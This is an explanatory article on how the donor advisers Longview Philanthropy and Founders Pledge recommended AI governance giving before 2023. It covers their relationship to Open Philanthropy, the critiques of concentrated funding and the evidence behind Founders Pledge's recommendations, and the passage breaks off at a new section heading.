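# How Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge advised donors on AI governance before 2023

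## Who funded AI governance before 2023 and what a donor adviser did

Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge are donor advisers, organisations that research giving opportunities and recommend them to donors, who make the final decision. Both started in London in the 2010s. Their clients gave to many causes, including vitamin supplements and preventing nuclear war. Some gave to AI governance, which is research and policy work on how governments, companies and international bodies should steer the development of advanced AI. The same donors often also paid for technical safety research, a separate activity in which scientists work on the AI systems themselves.

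### The field and its work, 2016–2022

Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, few people worked on the governance of advanced AI. They wrote reports, briefed officials, trained students for policy careers, and spent a good deal of effort working out which policies would help. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on risks from advanced AI, described its view of the field in a post from the end of 2020, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It defined AI governance broadly, to include the norms, laws, politics and institutions that shape AI's effects on society, but its own interest was in "transformative AI", meaning software with an impact on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. It acknowledged that relatively few people in AI policy shared this focus. The subject was speculative and lay beyond the planning horizon of most institutions.

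A separate community worked on AI ethics, including bias, transparency and surveillance. Campos and Schiff observe in their scholarly history, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, that government strategy papers on AI very commonly include long sections on ethics. They write that the people who worried about extreme risks concentrated on technical research until public attention in 2022 and 2023 pulled many of them towards policy.

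Part of the difficulty was that a policy could backfire. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might favour AI development in states with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy called this "sign uncertainty" and illustrated it with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The grant's expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 a unit. If the grant has the same 40% chance of success but also a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, its expected value drops to 40 − 20 = 20 units, at $50,000 a unit.

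A funder who reasons this way will want to learn which goals are worth pursuing before paying anyone to pursue them. Open Philanthropy therefore favoured research on how AI might develop, scholarships and career advice, training for officials, and advocacy for the few goals it had come to think were worth pursuing. Its grants went to organisations including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the Wilson Center in Washington and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford.

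### Open Philanthropy's place in the field

Open Philanthropy grew out of a 2011 partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The partnership was called GiveWell Labs until 2014, then the Open Philanthropy Project, and from about December 2019 Open Philanthropy, according to *Coefficient Giving*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The organisation became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

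Campos and Schiff call Open Philanthropy the main grantmaker in their sector and put its total at $330 million by 2023, including technical research as well as governance. The governance grants started slowly. Open Philanthropy's 2020 post lists 37 grants since 2015 that it hoped would have at least some effect on AI governance, and roughly estimates how much of each paid for such work. The estimate was above 90% for 22 of them, and 14 of those 22 were made in 2020. Open Philanthropy explained that its spending varied widely from year to year, depending on staff time and on which opportunities it happened to discover. So even the largest funder could miss a good proposal because its staff lacked time, which left some for others to find.

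Donors besides Open Philanthropy included Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute in 2015. Effective Altruism Funds, which is open to small donors, started in 2017, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, began making grants in 2019. It is hard to calculate how much they all gave to governance compared with Open Philanthropy, because private gifts seldom appear in public records.

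The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* shows who had paid for GovAI, a leading AI governance organisation, by July 2022. Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. The figures come from the funders' own published grants. Open Philanthropy supplied a little under 80% of the total.

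That is a narrow estimate. It counts three funders and one grantee, leaves out private donors, and uses a grantee that was always a likely recipient of Open Philanthropy's money, GovAI. The estimate may also miss what Open Philanthropy paid while GovAI was still part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But the general picture is not much disputed. As late as October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) described the organisation and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety.

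### Founders Pledge

David Goldberg launched Founders Pledge in 2015. He recalls in its *10 Year Impact Report* that the idea came from a line in his notebook asking what would happen if company founders gave away a share of their stock. Members promise to give a percentage of their personal proceeds to charity when they sell shares in their company, and Founders Pledge tells job applicants that this promise is legally binding. Members pay nothing for research, advice or the handling of the money, because separate gifts cover Founders Pledge's expenses. In *YC and Founders Pledge*, Altman (2016) recommended the scheme to the start-ups of Y Combinator, the investment programme he then ran. He wrote that signing took about five minutes and that founders could decide on the recipients later.

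Founders Pledge's members were mostly technology entrepreneurs. By 2022 they included people behind Skype, Spotify and DeepMind, according to Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge General Fund*, so at least one member had helped build advanced AI.

A pledge can take years to become a donation, and may never become one. Founders Pledge values a pledge by multiplying the company's valuation, the member's shareholding and the percentage pledged, so someone who owns 20% of a $50 million company and pledges 10% counts as pledging $1 million. If the company fails, charity gets nothing. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with David Goldberg* (2017), the notes of a call that September, records that members had made 1,021 pledges worth about $338 million, but only 29 members had sold anything, for an expected $18.24 million to charity. Start-ups took roughly seven years on average to get from their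 first major round of investment to a sale, so much of what members pledged in 2017 was unlikely to reach charities before the 2020s.

By the end of 2022, Founders Pledge had 1,767 members in 39 countries. Its *2022 Impact Report* puts their grants through the organisation since 2015 at $284 million, of which $66 million, less than a quarter, went to charities and funds on its recommended list. Members were free to give the rest elsewhere, such as to a favourite hospital or an old school, so the total for "money moved" includes grants to charities that were not on the list.

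AI was a small part even of the recommended giving. The clearest evidence is in the *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2021) of Founders for Good, then the legal name of Founders Pledge. Grants that year came to £32.0 million, and the accounts name the 16 largest recipients, which received £21.4 million in total. Two climate organisations and two climate funds received £6.7 million of that. Two other recipients did technical research on AI safety. Only one of the 16, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which received £1.4 million, was plainly a policy institute with AI in its remit.

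The AI share of Founders Pledge's grants the following year cannot be worked out from its *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2022), which names the recipients of only £9.3 million out of £41.3 million. The rest went out in smaller grants. The largest named sum, £1.7 million, went to a schools programme in Africa. The second largest, £1.6 million, went to a new laboratory at Berkeley to study military technology, including AI.

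### Longview Philanthropy

Natalie Cargill, a London barrister who had also worked with the United Nations Human Rights Council, founded Longview in 2018 as Effective Giving UK. It has fewer and richer clients than Founders Pledge. Longview offers education, grant recommendations and reports on results to donors who give more than $1 million a year, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. The service is free, as it is at Founders Pledge. The $1 million threshold is the current one and may have been different in 2019.

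Longview has also had a much narrower set of causes. Its outlook was longtermist, meaning it treated improving the long-run future, including the lives of future generations, as a leading moral priority. In May 2022, the EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* listed its core areas as reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects), institutions for future generations, and research into which global problems matter most. AI governance was not listed separately, though it would fit under existential risk.

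The identities of donors who gave on Longview's advice are largely private. The publicly named donors are mostly people who helped pay Longview's own costs, such as Justin Rockefeller, and the EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* lists Open Philanthropy with them. Longview and Founders Pledge also had overlapping networks. Luke Ding, an investor who was a trustee of Founders Pledge in 2022, now sits on Longview's advisory board, according to Longview Philanthropy's *About*.

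### One recommendation, step by step

Longview Philanthropy describes its procedure in *Grantmaking*. For example, a policy institute might want money for two researchers on safety standards for advanced AI.

Longview's work begins well before its staff have heard of the institute. They map whole fields, looking for important problems that other funders neglect and that allow quick progress. Within a promising field, they and outside experts pick the sub-fields where extra money would achieve the most, which might include safety standards. Staff and experts then draw up a longlist of projects that includes our institute.

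If the grant looks strong enough, Longview opens an investigation. Staff first ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, which premises the case for it rests on, what would happen if Longview recommended nothing, and how competent the two researchers and their manager are. They also ask about the track record of this kind of work, its cost-effectiveness, how the grant might fail and what harm it could do. The risk of harm is a serious concern for an AI governance grant, for the reason shown in Open Philanthropy's arithmetic.

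In the second stage, staff must resolve all remaining questions, including any that came up along the way. They set the budget and write down concrete predictions about the grant's effects. The institute then requires at least two team members to consider the grant exceptional.

The donor now receives a written report with a summary of how the money should lead to results, the premises and evidence, numerical predictions the donor can check later, and a monitoring plan. It also gives the best case against the grant and Longview's reasons for recommending it anyway. A donor with no background in AI policy would struggle to make the case against alone, and it is probably the most useful part for a reader who wants to disagree.

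If the donor agrees, Longview checks the institute's governance and legal registration and asks about any big changes ahead. The donor then sends the money from a foundation or other giving account, and the institute signs a letter confirming receipt. At regular check-ins, staff ask how the grant has done against expectations and whether they would make it again. Renewing the grant requires a new investigation.

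All this describes recent practice. The same page mentions a Frontier AI Fund, and Longview now lists ten people on its AI grantmaking team. It is uncertain how much of this Longview did in 2019 or 2021. Longview says it was looking for projects on faster vaccine production before COVID-19, so it was doing some mapping of fields in its first two years. But in spring 2022 it was still recruiting a grantmaker for existential risks other than nuclear war, so generalists probably handled AI proposals before then.

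Founders Pledge's early practice is better documented, thanks to Goldberg's 2017 call, and it ran in a different order, starting with the member. After a member sold a company, the research director called to ask about their ethical views, interests and limits on where they would give. Staff put together a package from their own research and that of partners such as GiveWell. They sent it to the member six to eight weeks later and held a second call, after which the member decided. In 2022 Founders Pledge gave tailored advice to 136 members, who followed 60% of the recommendations.

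Whether the donor or the adviser chose the cause first affected which donors heard about AI governance. A Founders Pledge member who wanted to help schools would probably leave with a recommendation about schools. Longview's staff had already chosen the field, so a donor there was more likely to hear about AI, whether or not they had asked.

### Three routes for the money

In the classic form of advice, the adviser writes a report for the donor, who then gives directly to the grantee. Founders Pledge calls these gifts advised grants. Introducing Yang's *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants* on the EA Forum, a colleague at Founders Pledge explains that donors make these grants on the organisation's recommendation, typically through its own giving accounts. These accounts are donor-advised funds, which means the donor pays in, the charity becomes the legal owner of the money, and the donor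 suggests where it should go. Founders Pledge's trustees, or staff they have authorised, formally approve each grant.

A donor can instead give to a pooled fund, which combines money from many donors and has managers who choose the grants. Founders Pledge opened funds for global health and for climate in 2020, according to the EA Forum, and a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which covers AI among other dangers, in late 2022. Longview and Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income, set up the Longtermism Fund, now called the Emerging Challenges Fund. Pooled funds were small before 2023. Founders Pledge's funds for health, climate and animal welfare together paid out about $3.3 million in 2022, when its members' grants totaled $67 million.

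The remaining option is to give the money to another grantmaker and let it choose the recipients. Founders Pledge's 2022 accounts include £828,514 for Emergent Ventures, a programme at George Mason University that picks its own grantees. A donor interested in AI could similarly give to Effective Altruism Funds, whose managers had already chosen to support GovAI.

These routes differ in who decides where the money goes, so they also differ in what credit the adviser can claim. With a direct gift, the adviser can claim to have influenced someone who might have given anyway. A fund manager makes the choice directly. An adviser who passes money to another grantmaker may have added a donor, but no new judgement about where the money should go. Totals can hide these differences. Founders Pledge counted £4.0 million as grants to climate funds in 2021, but the money had only moved into another fund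 at that point.

A policy institute has reason to care who its donors are, as well as how much they give. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argued in 2025 that a group working on European policy benefits from having recognisably European funders, and that many of Open Philanthropy's best grantees want only a minority of their income from any single source. An adviser with a list of London entrepreneurs was well placed to help with that. This does not show that Longview and Founders Pledge actually brought such donors to AI governance before 2023, or to work that Open Philanthropy had not already picked out.

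## Three views of what the advisers achieved

Writers on AI risk funding disagree about what advisers like Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge contributed. Some credit them with bringing in donors whom Open Philanthropy would never have met. Others think they mostly directed new donors' money to organizations Open Philanthropy had already chosen. A third group agrees that the advisers and Open Philanthropy made much the same choices, but sees nothing wrong with that.

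Most of this writing concerns either a single fund or the whole field of existential risk, and criticisms of the field may not apply to the two London advisers.

### The advisers widened the circle of donors

This argument starts from the fact that Open Philanthropy mainly gave away one couple's fortune, whereas Founders Pledge had many entrepreneurs as members. Nichols, Founders Pledge's director of communications, lists the people behind Klarna, Wise and Unity among its members, and AI safety among the causes members fund. Someone who signed a pledge while working at a start-up and sold the company years later had no particular reason to hear from Open Philanthropy.

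Some members were exceptions, including people behind DeepMind, who knew about the subject long before any adviser could bring it up. Campos and Schiff recount that DeepMind's founders met their first investor, Peter Thiel, through Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute was one of the first to work on the danger of AI causing human extinction.

For everyone else, AI governance was hard to understand. A donor who has just sold a payments company can see how a vitamin supplement helps a child more quickly than how a research paper on international AI agreements helps anyone. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Dhaliwal and Harris, 2022), a post on the EA Forum, makes the fullest case for advisers as people who explain the field to donors. Townsend was a researcher at Giving What We Can and Dhaliwal was Longview's chief executive. The fund would favour organisations whose case for support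 most donors interested in longtermism could follow, and would explain each grant to people with little background knowledge.

Townsend and colleagues contrasted the new fund with the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small and medium grants to individuals and young organisations. They thought the older fund was excellent for donors who already knew the subject well, but expected newcomers to prefer supporting larger organisations. One commenter who had helped to plan the new fund was glad to have an option "less weird" than the old one. Townsend and colleagues had large ambitions for the new fund and pointed to GiveWell, which by then moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had received money from more than a hundred thousand individual donors.

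They also thought that some grantees would gain from having many donors, regardless of the total given. Their example was a group that promotes longtermist ideas to the general public, which might be more effective with a broad base of supporters. Policy institutes also have reasons to want several donors. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving added that a wider funder base would make the field more resilient and let it explore more research directions. Coefficient Giving has an interest in making this argument, because new donors would share its costs, but it also knows better than anyone how many grantees depend on it.

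Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Open Philanthropy was not going to reach these donors itself.
2. The donors would not have given to AI governance unless somebody explained it in terms they could follow.
3. Without the advice, they would have spent the money on other causes or kept it.
4. Policy organisations gain from having several sources of income, over and above the money.

If all four are true, the advisers achieved something even when they recommended an organisation that Open Philanthropy already supported. A first-time donor to GovAI gives it another source of income, no matter who identified GovAI first.

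Founders Pledge now makes a bolder claim for its own funds, saying its managers shape and launch projects that "would otherwise never exist" and fill gaps in what others support. This claim is about judgement as well as money, and it needs different evidence, such as named projects that Open Philanthropy had turned down or never seen. It also describes the funds as they are today, not as they were before 2023.

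There is also some tension within the argument, because an adviser who wants grants that newcomers can understand will lean towards established organisations, which a large funder is most likely to have found already. A reader of the Longtermism Fund announcement asked whether the best opportunities might therefore be too obscure for the fund. Another commenter replied that skilled grantmakers could recognise an excellent but obscure project and forward it to someone else, and Townsend agreed. The project might well be funded that way, but another funder would be making the decision, and the adviser's donors would still be paying for more familiar work.

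### The advisers repeated Open Philanthropy's choices

The opposing argument comes from a general criticism of concentrated funding, which Cremer and Kemp (2021) put in academic form in *Democratising Risk*. Both worked in the field they criticised, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By their count, Open Philanthropy had made $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI by December 2021, some of it for work unrelated to existential risk. It had also given over $14 million to Cremer's institute.

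Cremer and Kemp object mainly to the beliefs behind the field, not to the size of the sums. They argue that it grew up around a "techno-utopian approach", whose adherents see great value in humans becoming something more than human, judge actions by the total well-being produced, and give the far future priority over most present concerns. Few people hold all of these beliefs, and Cremer and Kemp think it risky to base decisions about humanity's survival on them alone when moral philosophers agree on so little. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defines an elite as a group that has decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist by that definition, and they add that its wealthy backers often hold advisory positions as well.

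Cremer and Kemp give an example of how shared beliefs narrow policy. The philosopher Toby Ord, who ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, recommends research into making advanced AI safe. They object that he prefers this to delaying AI, halting it or putting it under democratic control. They found the same advice in a report for British policymakers from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which received a large grant through Founders Pledge in 2021. Cremer and Kemp do not mention the grant, and they name neither Founders Pledge nor Longview when they discuss who funds the field. But their argument would apply to the grant, because the money came from one or more entrepreneurs and supported a think tank that, by Cremer and Kemp's account, carried the advice of prominent existential risk scholars into government.

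In *Democratising Risk, or how EA deals with critics*, a forum post that accompanied the paper, Cremer (2021) objected to "a handful of wealthy donors and their advisors" dictating how a whole field develops. "Advisors" could cover both Longview and Open Philanthropy's own staff, and the post does not make clear which she meant. She wanted to break up big funding bodies, and Founders Pledge, which advises hundreds of clients, looks like a step in that direction. She also wanted organisations to depend less on technology billionaires, and Founders Pledge, whose clients include technology entrepreneurs, helps less with that.

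*Doing EA Better* (2023) comes closest to criticising the advisers directly. About ten members of the effective altruism movement wrote it anonymously and posted it in January 2023, two months after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the movement's largest donors. They describe Open Philanthropy, and FTX before its collapse, as having an "almost hegemonic" funding role in many areas of existential risk reduction. They list Longview among the organisations that began with Open Philanthropy's money or grew on it, and say that many other grantmaking bodies in the movement, probably most, also get a significant share of their funds from it. The essay makes no further argument about Longview, and the rest of it is about the movement as a whole.

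Their account of a scheme at the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, is more useful for thinking about advisers. The fund let outsiders, called regrantors, propose grants. The scheme was less decentralised than it looked, because the fund chose the regrantors, most of whom shared the movement's usual opinions, and still had to approve every grant. A donor adviser's clients have more freedom than the regrantors did, because they make the final decision. But a client who knows nothing about AI policy will rely heavily on the adviser, so it matters a good deal where the adviser's opinions come from.

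The social circle was small. *Doing EA Better* mentions that six of Open Philanthropy's staff, which it estimates to be about a tenth, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Founders Pledge lists Luke Ding, who has held posts with both advisers, and Max Daniel of Open Philanthropy among the people behind its Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests gifts for use much later. Open Philanthropy has paid about $4 million towards Longview's operating costs. None of this proves that anyone copied anyone else, and people in a small field tend to know each other.

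Campos and Schiff point out that some of the dangers in question may only appear in the future, which leaves funders with little useful feedback on what works. Without feedback, a funder's main protection against error is someone else's opinion, so it matters whether the advisers thought alike, because a second opinion helps only if it was formed independently. Campos and Schiff also report a criticism by Lazar and Nelson, again aimed at the whole field, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

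Suppose, for illustration, that half of all projects are good, and a grantmaker approves 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A project it approves has a 70% chance of being good. If a second grantmaker with the same record and unrelated mistakes also approves the project, the chance rises to 0.49 ÷ 0.58, or about 84%. If the second grantmaker simply follows the first, the chance stays at 70% because the second approval adds no information, though donors may feel more confident when they see two supporters.

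The repetition argument is that more donors did not mean more independent judgement. In a field with little feedback, another funder is valuable largely for its separate judgement. The advisers shared Open Philanthropy's outlook and many of its contacts, and people in that position tend to choose the same grantees and overlook the same ones.

In her post, Cremer also wrote that senior scholars had privately told her and Kemp that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She did not know whether the fear was justified. Staff at Open Philanthropy and EA Funds replied under the post that they welcomed such work, and EA Funds said it was interested in funding it. *Doing EA Better* described these promises as sincere but insufficient, arguing that word of a heretical application would spread because the funders knew each other so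 well. A donor adviser would be a real alternative for researchers with that worry if it formed its own opinion of their proposal instead of first calling Open Philanthropy.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, goes furthest in criticizing concentrated money. According to Fortune (2025), she has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or even moratoriums on it, and argues that much of their money comes from a small circle including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She estimates that the circle has spent over $1 billion in total on existential risk from AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her research covers the whole network of groups, so the case against the two advisers has to be inferred from it.

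The critics agree that the money is concentrated but disagree about what it pays for. Cremer and Kemp complained that the field neglected moratoriums, and *Doing EA Better* found "little to no support" for bans on building human-level AI. Weiss-Blatt complains that the same donors pay for campaigns in favour of such bans. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since much changed between 2021 and 2025. The fact that a few people's money dominates a field does not show that they chose badly.

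One part of the general criticism favours the advisers. *Doing EA Better* warned that a movement reliant on a few fortunes from two closely linked industries could suddenly lose its income, as had just happened to FTX's grantees. Extra donors reduce that danger even if they all support the same organisations. Founders Pledge's members would reduce it less than their number suggests, because a crash in technology shares would hit most of them at once.

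### The overlap did no harm

Townsend and colleagues expected the objection that their fund's gifts would be fungible, meaning other funders would give less to the same organisations in response. They agreed that this would often happen, at least in the early stages, but did not think it was much of a problem. If their grants freed up money elsewhere, they wrote, "we see that as a good thing".

For example, an established policy institute and an untested researcher with an odd idea might each need $500,000. Open Philanthropy has the staff to assess the odd idea, while a newcomer advised by Longview is comfortable funding only the institute. If the newcomer funds the institute, Open Philanthropy can fund the researcher, and both projects go ahead. An adviser determined to prove its independence might steer the newcomer away from the institute because Open Philanthropy already liked it, which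 would help nobody. Townsend and colleagues hoped for roughly this division of labour, in which individual donors support the organisations that want many donors and other funders concentrate on more specialised work.

Their second reply relies less on cooperation. Good projects were going unfunded because they fell just short of what funders required. The FTX Future Fund accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round. If new donors add to the total, funders can lower their requirements and support some of the projects that fell just short.

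People who hold this view also see nothing wrong with borrowing expertise. When a commenter asked who at the Longtermism Fund knew enough to judge AI grants, the reply was that people with that expertise, including some at Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, would "heavily" inform them. Critics who object to advisers repeating other funders' judgments see this as an admission, while supporters of coordination see it as prudent for a small team that cannot hire a specialist for every kind of catastrophe. The reply concerned one new fund, and Longview may have handled its advice to private clients differently.

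Cremer's post prompted an argument about whether research funding should depend on agreement with the funder. One commenter had written that it should not. Another answered that a Christian foundation may surely prefer applicants who believe in the Bible, and an animal charity may prefer people who care about animals. The first doubted that choosing research this way would be as good for finding the truth. Both have a point. People who share a goal will reach it faster by dividing the work, but this does not help them notice that the goal, or their idea of how to reach it, is mistaken.

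Townsend and colleagues acknowledged this limit, warning that donors whose values differed from those of Longview and Open Philanthropy might not want to give to the fund. The defence therefore works well for a donor who came to Longview already convinced of longtermism. But if a Founders Pledge member has other priorities, Open Philanthropy may spend the money it saves elsewhere, on something the member would never have chosen. The defence will also not persuade Cremer and Kemp, because it depends on the shared priorities being sound, which they dispute.

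### Where the views part

Suppose a software founder gives $200,000 to GovAI in 2021 on an adviser's recommendation. All three views could be correct about the gift. GovAI has a new donor, the adviser has chosen an organisation that Open Philanthropy had already chosen, and Open Philanthropy may now spend a little more on something else. The views differ on how much each of these facts matters and how often it was true.

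- Who made the judgement? An adviser may investigate a grantee from scratch, check another funder's findings, or pass on a trusted colleague's opinion. The widening argument can live with any of these. The repetition argument is strongest if the last was common.
- How alike were the choices, and why? There were few organisations to choose from before 2023, so even advisers who had never spoken to Open Philanthropy would have shared some of its grantees. Two kinds of case say more than the overall overlap: organisations that an adviser supported first, and organisations it supported after Open Philanthropy had declined.
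- Was the money additional? It was not if the donor would have given to AI governance anyway, or if Open Philanthropy cut its own grant by the same amount. The defenders of coordination mind only the first of these, provided the donor shares Open Philanthropy's aims.
- Were the advisers independent? Open Philanthropy helped to pay for both of them. An adviser can take a funder's money and still disagree with it, so the thing to look for is whether either of them ever did.

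## How Founders Pledge chose what to recommend

Founders Pledge was recommending organisations that work on advanced AI by 2019. For about two years it relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's research and told its members so. From 2022 it also backed projects that its own researchers had assessed or helped to design, mostly concerning AI in war and diplomacy.

### The 2019 report

John Halstead wrote *Safeguarding the future* for Founders Pledge in January 2019, and an updated version followed in December 2020, according to the EA Forum. Founders Pledge also published a short version, *Existential risk summary* (2019).

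Founders Pledge argued that, whatever a member values, most of it is probably still to come, because humans have existed for about 200,000 years and civilisation could last for millions more. Humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes throughout those 200,000 years, which suggests that natural risks are small, but man-made risks are newer and growing. Founders Pledge thought the chance of a global catastrophe this century was "plausibly greater than 1 in 100".

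Founders Pledge also thought governments would tend to neglect the problem. Future people cannot vote or pay for protection. No country gets the full benefit of preventing a worldwide disaster, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. People also react to a hundred million deaths much as they react to one million. Founders Pledge presented this neglect to the entrepreneurs it advised as an opportunity, like the large, uncrowded markets where venture capitalists make their best returns.

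Founders Pledge judged biotechnology and advanced AI to be the greatest threats, ahead of nuclear war and climate change. It noted that even the limited AI systems of the time could do what their designers specified instead of what the designers wanted. This is usually trivial in a narrow task, but a far more capable system connected to a country's infrastructure could do great damage. Such a system could also make one state "unassailably powerful".

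Founders Pledge covered AI governance in one sentence, describing the work as "in the early stages" and suggesting funding for research on the coordination problems that advanced AI would raise and for advocacy to make governments aware of them. It made five suggestions for pandemics, some of them quite concrete, such as spare capacity for making vaccines and ventilators, but proposed no particular policy for AI. That was a fair reflection of the field, since Open Philanthropy was also still unsure in 2020 which policies would help, but it gave members little idea of what a gift to AI governance would pay for.

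### Five recommendations and when they appeared

The summary now ends with five recommendations. Founders Pledge marks the page as last updated in 2019, but a footnote cites Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, so at least part of the page is newer and the recommendations have to be dated from other evidence. The EA Forum's entries on three of the recommended organisations, including *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, mention only four recommendations, probably because the editors counted institutions and left out the fifth, which is one professor's research.

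- **The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)** at the University of California, Berkeley does technical research on AI systems that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. CHAI (2019) announced the recommendation on 12 June 2019, so it was almost certainly in the original report.
- **The Center for Health Security** at Johns Hopkins University works on pandemic policy. It was probably in the original report too, because Founders Pledge was already corresponding with its staff in October 2018. The present write-up is by Clare and Goth (2020), in *Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University*, and dates from 21 December 2020.
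- **The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)** at Georgetown University studies AI and national security. Georgetown announced its launch on 28 February 2019, as Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, reported at the time. That was a month after the report came out. Founders Pledge's write-up discusses events of early 2020, so CSET probably joined the list that year.
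- **The Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programmes** probably joined in late 2020. Founders Pledge's *Nuclear Threat Initiative’s Global Biological Policy and Programs* cites correspondence from September of that year and an interview from October.
- **Philip Tetlock's forecasting research** at the University of Pennsylvania went through an evaluation in November 2020, according to Founders Pledge's *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk*.

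CSET is the only one of the five that works mainly on AI policy. If these dates are right, a member who wanted to fund AI governance in 2019 would have found only CHAI on the list, a technical research centre that also did some policy work. Its best-known professor, Stuart Russell, advised governments and wrote for the general public. GovAI is not among the five. Members may still have given to it, and Founders Pledge's public database, *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, omits some recipients for confidentiality.

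### What Founders Pledge took from Open Philanthropy

Above the five recommendations, Founders Pledge thanks "current and former staff at Open Philanthropy" for their expertise and background research. It adds that Open Philanthropy has made several unrelated grants to Founders Pledge. One was for $1.5 million in December 2020, the month of the update, according to Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)* (2020). That grant does seem unrelated, as nothing suggests that it depended on which charities Founders Pledge chose.

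The same thanks appear in the individual write-ups of CHAI, CSET, the Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, under the heading "Why do we trust this organization?" Each write-up also lists reasons for the recommendation, and the first is always that Open Philanthropy, "our research partner", rates the organisation among the highest-impact in its field.

Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* cites Daniel Dewey, "the expert we defer to in this area", for the view that CHAI was helping technical safety research to grow. The footnote refers to a list of suggestions for individual donors that Open Philanthropy's staff published in 2017. By late 2020 that judgement was about three years old, and CHAI had existed only since 2016.

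Founders Pledge also did its own research. Its researchers counted CHAI's papers at a major machine-learning conference and looked at where CHAI's alumni found jobs. They had exchanges with the Center for Health Security in 2018 and 2020. The clearest example is Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, by Aidan Goth. CSET supplied two case studies of its influence on policy and allowed Founders Pledge to publish one, in which CSET researchers had joined workshops while the US Department of Defense drafted ethical principles for its use of AI. Founders Pledge looked for in-depth studies of the principles' quality or CSET's part in them and found none. The supporting documents named two CSET staff as consultants, which Founders Pledge took as "some evidence" of a strong reputation.

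That is thin evidence, as Founders Pledge acknowledged. It recommended CSET mainly because the founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. It worried that CSET was new, but was reassured partly by Open Philanthropy's recommendation. It also admitted that it did not know how much of CSET's funding gap other donors would fill. This uncertainty seriously weakened the case for giving, because Open Philanthropy had already provided $55 million, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019).

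Founders Pledge did some work of its own on these four organisations, but it did not start from scratch. Its recommendation of CHAI was not independent of Open Philanthropy's, as anyone who read the credit would have known. The recommendation could still be useful to a founder who had never heard of CHAI.

The credit doesn't make clear how the work was divided. Open Philanthropy's staff might have shared their notes and answered questions, or they might have more or less picked the organisations. The credit also doesn't show whether Founders Pledge turned down anything Open Philanthropy liked, though there is one small hint that it did. In their published suggestions for individual donors, Open Philanthropy staff proposed the Ploughshares Fund for nuclear weapons and the Center for Health Security for pandemics. Founders Pledge also recommended the Center for Health Security, but it recommended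 no group for work on nuclear arms, even though its report covers nuclear war. It recommended the Nuclear Threat Initiative only for its biosecurity work. This could be a disagreement, or it could just follow from ranking nuclear war lower.

Howie Lempel, who had suggested the health centre, had since moved to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He is one of eleven people Founders Pledge thanks for comments on the 2019 report, along with Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy and three people who were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The commenters did not necessarily endorse the report's conclusions, but nearly all eleven belonged to the small community that already worried about these risks.

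Open Philanthropy's role in the recommendation of Tetlock's research is less clear. The general thanks to Open Philanthropy cover all five recommendations, but Founders Pledge's account of this evaluation does not mention it. Tetlock was trying to improve forecasts of rare disasters, which can take decades to check. One technique, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Members of Founders Pledge funded *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the paper that set out the method. When Founders Pledge reviewed the work in early 2022, Christian Ruhl, who had recently joined its research team, read the newer studies, including critical ones, and asked Tetlock about his other funding. He also asked whether new government interest in forecasting meant that the subject no longer needed donors. He decided that it still did, because the governments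 were using an older generation of methods. The investigation was substantive, though Ruhl had worked on forecasting before and may have been well disposed towards it. *Professor Philip Tetlock’s research on improving judgments of existential risk* (Goth, Clare and Ruhl, 2022) renewed the recommendation that March.

### The giving game

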